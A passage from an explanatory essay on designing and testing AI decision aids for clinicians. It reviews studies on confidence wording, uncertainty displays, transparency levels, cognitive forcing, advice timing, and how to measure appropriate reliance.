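The obvious remedy is to match the wording to the model's confidence. To estimate its effect, the researchers reanalyzed the second experiment using only the responses in which the two matched, for example where "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability. Readers' estimates for these responses were better calibrated than with the default explanations, and they distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately. This was a simulation, since no group of readers used a system that always matched its wording to its confidence.

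Even so, the readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They had learned when to doubt the model but did not know enough to correct its answers. Physicians might do better, because they know more medicine and can look up a dose.

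### What "likely" and "possible" mean

To match a model's words to its confidence, we need to know how people understand those words. Duan and colleagues collected 115 expressions of uncertainty from earlier psychological research, each with a value based on an average of 336 human ratings. On their scale, "impossible" is 0, "tossup" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. They instructed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use such expressions in their answers and scored each answer using the values of the expressions in it.

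These scores did better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, so the models' hedges carried some information. But the models used many phrases differently from people. When they used "possible", for example, their answers tended to be much less uncertain than people would take the word to mean.

Suppose physicians take "possible" to mean 40%, but a model is right 80% of the time when it writes "possible". The physicians will reject many of its right answers, although both sides use the word consistently. Duan and colleagues' method gives each phrase a new value, learned from how often a model's answers containing that phrase are right. The resulting scores separated right from wrong answers about as well as methods that need several answers to each question.

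A designer could use the same records to choose which words the software displays. If answers containing "possible" are right 80% of the time, the software can display "likely" instead, or whatever phrase the hospital's physicians understand as 80%. None of these studies tested this with readers.

Small differences in phrasing also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" made people rely less on wrong answers. The more impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective.

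### Scores for words, steps and whole answers

Villavicencio and colleagues tested where in an answer to show doubt. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o mini. Half the answers were wrong. Everyone read the same text and could open the links in it or search the web before deciding.

A quarter of the participants saw no confidence information. Another quarter saw a color behind each word, darker where the token probability was lower. The third group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with an uncertainty score for each. The last group saw one score for the whole answer. The researchers got the scores for the last two groups by asking the model to state its uncertainty.

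| Display | Agreed with the model | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Scores on words | 73.0% | 64.8% |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Coloring the words made people agree with the model more often, both when it was right (from 82.7% to 88.6%) and when it was wrong (from 51.7% to 57.3%). Because half of the model's answers were wrong, the accuracy gained from the first increase roughly equaled the accuracy lost from the second.

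It is unclear why marking doubtful words would make people more likely to agree with a model's output. Perhaps the many unmarked words looked as if they had been checked. Token probabilities are also a poor guide to which statements are doubtful, since a model may split probability between "usual" and "common" and then assign high probability to a wrong dose. Even so, some participants found the colors useful for deciding what to check.

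People checked answers less when the reasoning steps had scores. They opened links for 31.8% of the questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. With step scores, they searched in 15.7% of cases when the model was right and in 33.9% when it was wrong. The rate for wrong answers is almost the same as the overall rate without scores, so the drop in searches seems to have come mainly from right answers, where a search was least needed. The scores may have helped people choose when to search without making the searches any more successful. One participant searched carefully, felt very confident and still got only half of the questions right.

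The experiment shows that designers can't assume more detailed scores will make people more careful. It can't show that the level of detail alone caused these differences, because each display also had its own layout, and the word colors used a different confidence estimate from the other two.

### Confidence labels and sources in chatbots

People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them labels such as "85%". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, which would make further checking pointless. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

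In a survey of 1,000 US users, most said they check chatbot answers at least some of the time. They mainly search elsewhere or inspect the sources, and seldom use confidence information from the AI.

Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The answer came with no factuality indicator or with one of several, including confidence as a label or a percentage, source labels, and sources combined with more or less confident language. Both confidence and sources had a small effect on how accurate and trustworthy the answer seemed. The effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were skeptical of medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

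These ratings don't show whether an indicator would have changed how anyone used the advice. The interviews do give another reason to show a frequency, such as "85 of 100 answers with this score were right", instead of a bare percentage.

Readers can check a source, which gives it an advantage over a confidence figure. Warren and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on an answer. But people often don't open the links, and chatbots sometimes misrepresent a source or invent one. More people seem to read the relevant passage when it opens in a panel beside the answer.

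### Choosing what to check first

Mei and colleagues built U-Lens, a system for readers who cannot check everything in a long answer. It groups the doubtful parts into a short list, puts the most important first, and gives context and possible actions for each. They compared it with ordinary confidence marks in a test with 18 people, who could check only a limited amount of a text before passing it on. With U-Lens, people checked more efficiently and found the work less demanding. The sample was small. U-Lens also differed from the marks in several ways, so the study does not show which feature helped most.

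A list sorted by confidence alone can put the wrong claim at the top, because the most doubtful claim may not be the most important. Suppose checking a claim always reveals any error in it, and the hospital measures the harm of each error in minutes of extra work, as in the earlier rule for when checking is worthwhile. The following figures are invented.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Time to check | Harm avoided per minute |
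|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient is allergic to penicillin | 3% | 600 | 1 | 18 |
| The dose is 100 mg twice a day | 10% | 60 | 2 | 3 |
| Doxycycline is a common alternative | 20% | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |

The last column is the chance of an error times its harm, divided by the time to check. The allergy claim is the least doubtful of the three but by far the most worth checking. A display that colored only claims with more than a 5% chance of error would leave it unmarked.

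A clinician can check the allergy against the patient's record, so the software can show the entry, with its date, next to the sentence instead of a confidence estimate. It can likewise show the dose beside the hospital's drug guide. A confidence estimate is more useful for claims that no record can confirm or rule out, such as whether the shadow suggests pneumonia.

The hospital can check whether such a display works by putting a wrong dose in some test answers and counting how many physicians correct it.

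## What should the interface show, and when?

A drug guide beside the dose helps only if the physician has time to look at it. In an emergency, the physician has time to read very few facts, so designers have to choose which to show. They also have to decide whether to show the aid's advice before or after the physician has formed an opinion. These choices can change how long a decision takes and how many wrong recommendations the user catches, even if the model stays the same.

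### Information for people in a hurry

The National Academies committee expects people in fast operations to rely mainly on display transparency, but it also cites Miller (2021), who argued that operators in demanding military settings are too busy to evaluate a system while using it. On this view, information about the system belongs in training and briefings before an operation, or in debriefings afterward. Those who favor live displays reply that briefings soon go out of date if the system keeps learning. The committee did not settle the question and recommended studying each kind of operation separately.

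Designers can resolve part of the disagreement by separating facts that change with every case from facts that don't. Physicians can learn in a briefing that the X-ray aid gives too many alarms on portable scans, but the screen has to show when a particular patient's image is blurred.

Clinicians seem to want less explanation as they get used to a tool. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. These clinicians valued explanations most when first deciding whether to trust a tool, and in complex cases. A hospital could therefore show explanations by default for the first few months and on request after that. It should show them by default again whenever the supplier replaces the model.

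### Three levels of transparency

In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) sort the information a display can give about an automated system into three levels. They wrote for the US Army, whose operators supervise robots and unmanned vehicles, but the levels also fit a hospital decision aid that recommends treatment.

| Level | What the display shows | Hospital example |
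|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | "Scan read. Start doxycycline." |
| 2 | Its reasons, and the limits it took into account | "Patch in left lung. Penicillin allergy." |
| 3 | The results it expects, and how uncertain they are | "Likely to improve in two days. Low certainty." |

The three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness, each of which builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues instead treat their own levels as separate kinds of information. They suggest that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

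In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the levels on people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an automated agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent. Each participant completed eight missions with level 1, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three.

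Showing the agent's reasons raised correct use of its advice by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty raised them by a further 2% and 14%. If these are percentage points, the reasons improved decisions overall by about 11 points, and the uncertainty by another 6.5 (5/8 × 2 + 3/8 × 14). If the agent were right 95% of the time, the same gains from uncertainty would improve decisions by only 2.6 points, because there would be little wrong advice to reject.

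The reasons probably helped because the participants had information that the agent lacked. Similarly, a physician who has examined a patient can notice when a recommendation does not account for something found in the exam. The experiment could not test the suggestion that busy operators can do without level 2, because no participant saw levels 1 and 3 without level 2. It also tested how people choose a plan, not how they react to a sudden failure.

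In 2022 Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies of automation transparency and found significant support for using it to reduce "out-of-the-loop" problems, in which people who have left a task to automation are slow to notice a failure or take over. But the National Academies committee points out that transparency studies have displayed very different information, so it is hard to tell which kinds help most.

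Findings conflict on whether showing operators more information increases their workload. Chen and colleagues expected that it would, because operators would have more to read, unless the display also did some of their calculations for them. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers two more experiments, also concludes that the benefits need not come with a higher workload. But a 2019 study by Kunze and colleagues, which the committee cites, found that uncertainty information increased workload. In a separate evaluation of a vehicle display, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable even though operators performed better. A well-designed display can therefore improve error recovery without taking measurably more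 time, but designers cannot assume that every panel they add will do the same.

### Asking people to think first

Most decision aids show their advice immediately. A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance of that advice and makes the user think. Before the idea was applied to AI, medicine and aviation used it in checklists and in "diagnostic time-outs", when doctors stop to reconsider a diagnosis.

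Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen displayed a message that the AI was processing the image. The analysis covered 199 people.

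| | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient, AI wrong | Rated complexity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 3.19 |
| Advice at once | 56% | 8% | 2.64 |
| Made to think first | 57% | 27% | 2.95 |

When the AI's advice was wrong, thinking first raised error recovery from 8% to 27%, but people without AI did far better on the same meals. Overall accuracy barely changed. Three of every 12 meals came with wrong advice, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%. People caught more errors but made less use of good advice, and the two effects nearly canceled out. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the results give no reason to prefer a delay to a button.

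*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the designs that reduced overreliance most as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome for users. Buçinca and colleagues found milder reactions on average. People rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than immediate advice. They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust (3.72 against 3.91) and for wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but these differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a hospital that chose the interface its staff preferred might pick the one that lets the most errors through.

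Later studies have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people on psychiatric violence-risk decisions, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* likewise notes that people who enjoy such thinking gain more from forcing. *Who Does What?* mentions studies in which forcing may have worsened uncritical acceptance.

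An interface can also give only part of an explanation, so that the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this on 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. That fits the earlier account of the effort checking takes, since a complete path is easier to check than a partial one.

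### What thinking first costs in time

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) timed people who prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by following written rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI averaged 0.70. In the first experiment, 159 people worked in five-minute blocks, half of them with countdown timers on the screen. A "mixed" group got no AI advice on some puzzles, immediate advice on others, and advice on the rest after giving a first answer.

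| Advice shown | Score (no timer / timer) | Seconds per puzzle (no timer / timer) | Poor advice followed (no timer / timer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.58 / 0.59 | 63 / 41 | – |
| At once | 0.74 / 0.72 | 48 / 39 | 51% / 56% |
| After a first answer | 0.75 / 0.75 | 65 / 56 | 37% / 42% |
| Mixed | 0.70 / 0.65 | 61 / 44 | 59% / 65% |

Answering first added 17 seconds per puzzle, with or without the timer. At the timed speeds, a person would finish about 92 puzzles an hour with immediate advice and 64 with delayed advice, at nearly the same score per puzzle. "Poor advice" here includes medicines that were acceptable but not the best, so following it was not always a serious mistake.

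The effect of the timer seemed to carry over into the blocks without one, so Swaroop and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each of 316 people worked either entirely with timers or entirely without them. With timers, people who saw the advice at once were significantly faster than those who answered before seeing it, but they also followed significantly more of the poor advice. Without timers, neither difference was significant. Immediate advice therefore saves the most time under time pressure, when people are also least likely to check it. Showing advice immediately makes sense when a slow decision is more dangerous than an occasional wrong one, or when the aid is very rarely wrong.

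### Experts who answer first

Specialists may form an opinion quickly anyway, so recording it before the advice appears might take little extra time. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's results and could then revise them. Both groups spent about 190 seconds per image on average.

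When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its results from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing them. On the findings with the most reliable answers, the radiologists who answered first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less often when it was right (94% against 96%). Their overall accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for those who saw the results from the start and 94% for the AI alone. With so few radiologists, differences this small may be due to chance.

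The eight radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI and also rated it as less useful. So the design protected their judgment from the AI's errors mostly by giving the AI little influence over their answers. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports a related pattern among psychologists, who trusted and accepted AI recommendations more when these matched their own judgment. Writing down an answer may strengthen that tendency, because changing it means admitting a mistake.

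An interface can make a second opinion harder to ignore by showing exactly where it differs from the first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment of a case with the doctor's, listed the points of agreement and disagreement, and commented on each. In a trial with 70 US doctors, those who consulted the AI first scored 85% on written cases. Those who consulted it second scored 82%, up from 75% with ordinary references before they saw the AI's answer. All 14 doctors in the second group who did not chat further with the AI still changed something in their answers.

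The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance, but doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone. They took 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for the others. This gap was significant only after the researchers excluded six people who had not followed the instructions. The published scores do not separate the cases where the AI was wrong, so it is unclear which order better helped doctors recover from its errors.

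In the transcripts, the doctors had also pasted in their own answers along with the case. These answers appeared to influence the model's second opinion, which was supposed to be independent, even though the model had been instructed to analyze the case first. The software can prevent this by running the case through the model before passing on the doctor's answer.

Some aids give advice throughout a consultation, so there is no clear before or after. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested one with 13 Spanish family doctors in spoken consultations with simulated patients. The screen listed possible diagnoses and suggested questions while the doctor talked. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and their lists included the right one in 74.6% of cases with the aid, compared with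 62.3% without it. Consultations took 10.7% longer with the aid. The doctors without the aid had no reference works either, so the gain over normal practice may be smaller.

When the aid was wrong, doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time. Doctors who had not seen it made the same mistake 38.8% of the time, so the display accounted for at most 17 percentage points, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .09).

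Patients may also care about when the doctor consults the AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people who read descriptions of consultations disliked doctors' use of diagnostic AI unless the doctor had made an independent assessment first. Their willingness to follow the medical advice changed less.

Whether users should answer before seeing the aid's advice therefore depends on the user and the case. Asking them to answer first makes most sense when the aid's errors are harmful and the physician is good enough to catch them. When the aid is much more accurate than its users, as it was with the veterinary radiologists, requiring them to answer first may mainly preserve their mistakes.

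### Displays without a recommendation

A display can also leave out the recommendation. Zhang and Hußmann (2021), in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, argue that asking users to approve or reject a finished answer turns them into supervisors of a machine, a role people perform badly. They prefer tools that the user steers, such as a system by Cai and colleagues that finds medical images similar to the one a doctor is examining. The doctor can crop the image to the part that matters, pin a good example or move a slider to give a feature more weight. The results can be useful even if some are poor matches.

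A simpler version lists the evidence for and against each option. For the X-ray patient, the screen could show the fever and the white patch under "for pneumonia", the enlarged heart under "for heart failure", and the evidence against each. The user has to weigh the evidence, which takes longer than reading one answer. The medical-question experiment with 192 people gives little support for such layouts, because a diagram of arguments for and against the model's claim did not improve accuracy. But that display included the model's answer, so the experiment did not test the layout without one. Like forcing designs, explanations without a recommendation also seem to help people more if they enjoy effortful thinking.

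Error recovery cannot measure how well these displays work, because they contain no recommendation to reject. An experimenter can instead put a false or irrelevant item in the evidence and count how often it leads people to the wrong decision. The choice of items also matters, because showing five points in favor of pneumonia and one against amounts to an unstated recommendation.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied individual pieces of information that might advance a doctor's reasoning. They designed eight kinds for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These included unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done and a recommended plan. In one interface, the doctor chose a plan and saw the patient's risk of needing a second-line drug under it, as well as how often doctors had chosen it for similar patients.

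Sepsis suits this approach because doctors often disagree about how much fluid to give and when to start drugs that raise blood pressure, and guidelines cannot settle every case. The researchers interviewed six intensive care teams and asked 25 physicians to think aloud while they treated complex cases on the screen. Some cues, for example, helped physicians resolve contradictions in a case, and others led them to consider alternatives. Physicians valued cues that fitted the decision they were making and added something they did not know.

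The interviews and think-aloud sessions do not show how much time the cues took to use or whether they prevented errors. A cue can also mislead. If most doctors gave similar patients a lot of fluid, the screen will show a high percentage even if less would have been better.

### Aids that sometimes give no advice

An aid can also withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Noti and Chen, whose work Swaroop and colleagues describe, trained a program to show an AI's recommendations about which defendants would reoffend, but only when the AI was more likely than the person to be right. Joint performance improved. Ma and colleagues found similar results for income predictions.

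Suppose the X-ray aid would be right in 80 of 100 cases, but withholds its advice in 20 where it would be right only 4 times. It is then right in 76 of the 80 cases it answers. A physician who follows 90% of right advice and corrects 25% of wrong advice gets about 69 of those 80 right. If the same physician also gets 14 of the other 20 right unaided, the total is about 83, compared with 77 if the aid had answered every case. If the aid had withheld advice in 20 random cases instead, the total would be about 76. The design therefore depends on how well the aid separates the cases it would get right from those it would get wrong, and it may not recognize an unfamiliar image as one to leave to the physician.

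People may also rely more on advice that they see less often. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people who got immediate advice on only some puzzles followed more of the poor advice than people who got it on every puzzle, though the difference was not significant under time pressure. This would do little harm in the example, because only four wrong recommendations remain. Even if the physician stopped catching errors, only one more case would be decided wrongly.

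When the aid withholds advice, it should show a message that it has no reading and, if possible, why, rather than leave the screen blank. Chen and colleagues note that some operators take no precautions as long as no alert appears, so a physician might read a blank screen as "no pneumonia". The physician also needs time to take over. In the untimed alien puzzles, people took 63 seconds without advice and 48 with it, and the cases that an aid hands over are likely to be harder than average. In the Kunze study, uncertainty information helped people take over from an automated system, which suggests warning the physician before the handover, although the information also increased people's workload.

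### Requiring a signature

A hospital can also make the physician sign for a decision. In *Perceived Trust and Professional Identity Threat in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Ackerhans, Wehkamp and colleagues (2025) showed 292 people, about 95% of them medical students, a fictional decision aid that rated a patient at high risk of sepsis within 48 hours. The researchers varied whether the aid explained the risk, whether its treatment advice was detailed or general, and whether it required a signature.

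Explanations and detailed advice both increased trust in the aid. The signature made no significant difference to trust, but it increased respondents' sense that the aid threatened their professional role, for instance by reducing their control over clinical decisions. Perceived threat was low on average, at 1.9 on a five-point scale. Explanations reduced it by raising trust but also increased it directly, perhaps because they made the aid's abilities more visible. In an analysis that left out trust, explanations had no significant overall effect on perceived threat.

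The experiment recorded no decisions, so we can't tell whether a signature improves error recovery or how long it delays treatment. In terms of the earlier inequality, a signature might make an accepted error worse for the physician and so encourage checking. It might also encourage defensive choices, such as following the aid because a recorded disagreement would look worse if the patient died. Ackerhans and colleagues cite a study of electronic prescribing in which required signatures frustrated staff at first but became less of an obstacle over time. The staff may have accepted the responsibility, or they may have learned to sign without reading.

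## What has to be designed and tested beyond the screen?

A required signature is unlikely to make a physician more careful if forty patients are waiting and nobody is available to ask about a doubtful scan. In human-systems integration (HSI), a hospital designs and tests these working conditions along with the model and the display. This work starts before the hospital buys a decision aid and continues as long as anyone uses it.

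The US Department of Defense's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) covers testing during development. The department reasons that developers change an AI system repeatedly while others are still working out how people will use it, so testers have to inform both groups. It wants early tests of human-systems integration and of calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the system performs, because problems found late lead to costly rework. The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in which typical users try a system under realistic conditions.

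The same kind of rework can happen in a hospital. Suppose the X-ray aid's results appear only in the radiology department's software, which emergency physicians never open at night. If the hospital learns this after installation, it has to pay for a second connection and train everyone again, which it could have avoided by changing the requirement during planning.

### Dividing the work

An analyst should begin by watching how people work now. Suppose a radiologist at the hospital reads daytime chest X-rays within the hour, so the aid adds a third opinion at most. At night, one emergency physician reads the scans alone, and the aid provides the only second opinion until morning. A wrong result from the aid is more dangerous at night, even though the model and the screen are the same.

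The hospital also has to decide which tasks the aid will do. The National Academies committee concluded that this division of work strongly affects people's workload, situation awareness and the team's success in routine and new situations. It also wants more research on how these choices affect training needs, job satisfaction and whether people keep their skills. The X-ray aid could have any of the following roles.

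| Role of the aid | What the physician does | If the aid misses a pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts the queue | Reads every scan, likely cases first | The patient waits longer |
| Gives a second opinion | Reads every scan and compares | The physician may still catch it |
| Clears normal scans | Reads only the other scans | Nobody looks at the scan |

An error rate that is acceptable for sorting the queue could be far too high for clearing scans.

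Each role also takes staff time. If the aid flags 24 of the 120 scans and a physician needs four minutes to check each flag, the checks take 96 minutes of physicians' time a day. If eight of the flags come at night, the lone physician has to find 32 minutes between patients. Without that time, many flags will go unchecked, however clearly the screen presents them.

Staff also need a procedure for when they disagree with the aid or suspect an error. Mingels (2026) reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an aid's output within their existing work, while the experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. Clinicians also reported limited legal and organizational support for responding to an aid's errors. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these problems are, but better performance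 figures would not solve them. A hospital could start with a simple rule, such as letting a physician who disagrees with a result above 0.60 order a second X-ray or call the radiologist without writing a justification.

### Faults that no display can fix

An interface cannot make an unpredictable system understandable, because it can show only what somebody knows about the system. For example, it can give separate accuracy figures for portable and fixed scans only if someone has noticed that accuracy differs between them. Suppose the aid is 60% accurate on portable scans overall, but nobody has noticed that it is 90% accurate at one exposure setting and 30% accurate at another, each used for half of the scans. Even the best display can report only the 60%, so a physician who gets 70% right alone should ignore the aid on every portable scan, including those where it is 90% accurate.

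If an engineer discovers the cause, the physician can follow the aid at the first setting only and get 80% right. Changing the display's colors or wording could not have produced that gain. A confidence figure that dropped at the second setting would have helped, but such a figure would mean the errors were already partly predictable. Testers therefore need to find where the aid fails before designers refine the display. If they can't, the hospital should restrict the aid to cases where it behaves consistently.

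### Training and updates

The National Academies committee recommends training people and the AI system together as a team. It expects that formal instruction will not be enough, and wants simulated practice that includes disruptions, unusual cases and events nobody has encountered before. It also concludes that researchers still have to determine which training methods work.

A trainer could teach physicians about the X-ray aid with 30 archived scans, including some where the aid missed pneumonia behind the heart and some portable scans where it raised a false alarm. Before seeing the aid's answer for each scan, physicians predict whether it will be right. If their predictions are no better at the end of the session than at the start, the training has not improved their mental model of the aid, even if they enjoyed the session.

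An update can make part of this training obsolete. The committee calls for testing over a system's whole life, with attention to blind spots and to software drift, a gradual change in how the system behaves. Suppose an engineer tests the old and new versions of the X-ray model on 1,000 archived scans. The old version gets 800 right and the new one 820. The new version may have corrected 80 of the old one's errors and made 60 new ones. Physicians have had no chance to learn about those 60 errors, so the engineer should look for what those scans have in common and tell the staff before the switch.

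Between updates, the hospital can track how often physicians reject the aid's advice. If the rejection rate falls from 12% to 3%, the aid may have improved, or physicians may have stopped checking its advice. To find out which, someone has to compare a sample of the accepted advice with confirmed diagnoses.

### Measuring reliance

A trust questionnaire can't show whether people rely on a system appropriately. Raees and Papangelis adopt a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly, which a single rating of the whole system doesn't measure.

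Counting how often people agree with the aid is not enough either, although it measures behavior. The two physicians below each saw 80 correct and 20 incorrect recommendations.

| Physician | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Total followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 | 15 | 87 | 77 |
| B | 79 | 8 | 87 | 91 |

Both agreed with the aid 87 times, but B made 14 more correct decisions.

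If the physicians also record an answer before they see the advice, a tester can measure two kinds of reliance separately:

reliance on the aid = wrong first answers changed to right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice.

Suppose both physicians were initially right on 70% of cases, both when the aid was right and when it was wrong, and never changed an answer that matched the aid's. Then, when the aid was right, A changed 16 of 24 wrong answers (67%) and B changed 23 of 24 (96%). When the aid was wrong, A kept 5 of 14 right answers (36%) and B kept 12 of 14 (86%). A's larger weakness is giving up right answers, which a hospital would not learn from A's agreement rate or trust rating.

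A test in which participants answer before seeing the advice may overstate error recovery on a ward where the advice appears at once, because answering first can itself improve recovery.

Published experiments cannot replace a local test. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and only two used people experienced in the field or with AI. Seven studies used simulated AI. Measures meant to improve reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

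### A test plan for the X-ray aid

The hospital can begin by running the aid on every new chest X-ray for a month without showing the ward the results. Engineers compare the results with confirmed diagnoses and count how many flags the staff would have received each day. This tests the model on local patients before anyone's behavior affects the outcome.

The next stage is a simulation with ordinary staff. The hospital picks 24 physicians at random from the duty roster, including night shifts, because volunteers may be more skilled or more interested in AI than their colleagues. Each physician reads 50 archived X-rays with the aid and 50 without it, at normal speed and with the phone on. The advice appears immediately, as it would on the ward, and is wrong in 10 of the 50 cases. The half of the collection read with the aid varies by physician, so easy cases do not favor either condition.

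This yields 240 responses to wrong advice. If physicians corrected about 40% of the errors and all responses were independent, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. But a physician who misses one error is more likely to miss the next. With *m* responses from each physician and a correlation of ρ between them, *n* responses are worth only

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With ρ = 0.2, the 240 responses provide as much information as about 86 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 10 points. With the same number of responses, using 48 physicians with five errors each would narrow the margin to about 8 points, so recruiting more physicians is better than giving each one more cases.

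The testers then have to adjust for the planted errors. Suppose physicians follow 95% of the aid's correct advice and correct 40% of its wrong advice. In the simulation, where the aid is right 80% of the time, physicians using it would be right in 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 84% of cases, more than the aid alone. If the silent run showed that the aid is right 92% of the time on real patients, the same behavior would give 90.6%, slightly less than the aid alone. The true figure could be lower, because physicians may check less when errors are rare. If physicians are right in only 78% of cases without the aid, using it would still be a large improvement on current practice.

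Surveys and interviews help explain the behavior. A survey should ask physicians which kinds of scan the aid often gets wrong, because the hospital can check their answers against the aid's actual errors. In interviews, a tester shows each physician the wrong recommendations they accepted and asks what they were thinking. Their answers can point to different remedies, as in these invented examples.

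| Physician's explanation | Remedy to try |
|---|---|
| "I had no time to look." | More staff or fewer flags |
| "I thought it was good at these scans." | Training |
| "I took 0.15 to mean no pneumonia." | A different display |
| "I disagreed but had nobody to call." | A procedure |

People don't always know why they made a decision, so the hospital should test each remedy by measuring behavior again.

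Finally, the hospital introduces the aid on randomly chosen shifts and compares those shifts with the rest. It should decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the aid, such as more patients returning with a missed pneumonia. After each update, the staff can repeat a short version of the simulation.

### Why experience may not correct a wrong belief

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians could learn an aid's weaknesses from their patients' outcomes, which might make training less important. The physicians treated imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI labeled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The labels were worthless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. Each physician saw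 60 patients one at a time, decided whether to give the drug, and learned at once whether the patient had recovered.

The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. They then rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100, averaging 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. Vinas and colleagues count 50 as correct for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. A physician who thought only of treated patients might have answered 70. Either way, both groups should have received the same rating.

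The physicians' choices made the labels look better than they were. The table applies the recovery rates to the average number of patients treated.

| AI's label | Treated (of 30) | Recovered after treatment | Recovery rate if treated | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity | 27 | 19 | 70% | 19 |
| Low sensitivity | 17 | 12 | 70% | 14 |

A physician who remembered only how many patients in each group recovered would conclude that the labels were right. The physician could see the error only by comparing recovery rates among treated patients, which is hard to do from memory across 60 cases. The belief also led to fewer recoveries, since treating all 30 patients in the second group would have led to about 21 recoveries instead of 14.

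The experiment also illustrates the weakness of questionnaires. Physicians rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither these ratings nor their general attitudes toward AI significantly predicted how often they gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels.

In a second experiment, the drug helped no one, but the participants again generally trusted the labels and failed to realize this. In these online tasks, they knew nothing about a patient except the label. Real doctors also have a chart and an examination, so they have more chances to notice a mistake, but their feedback is slower and less complete.

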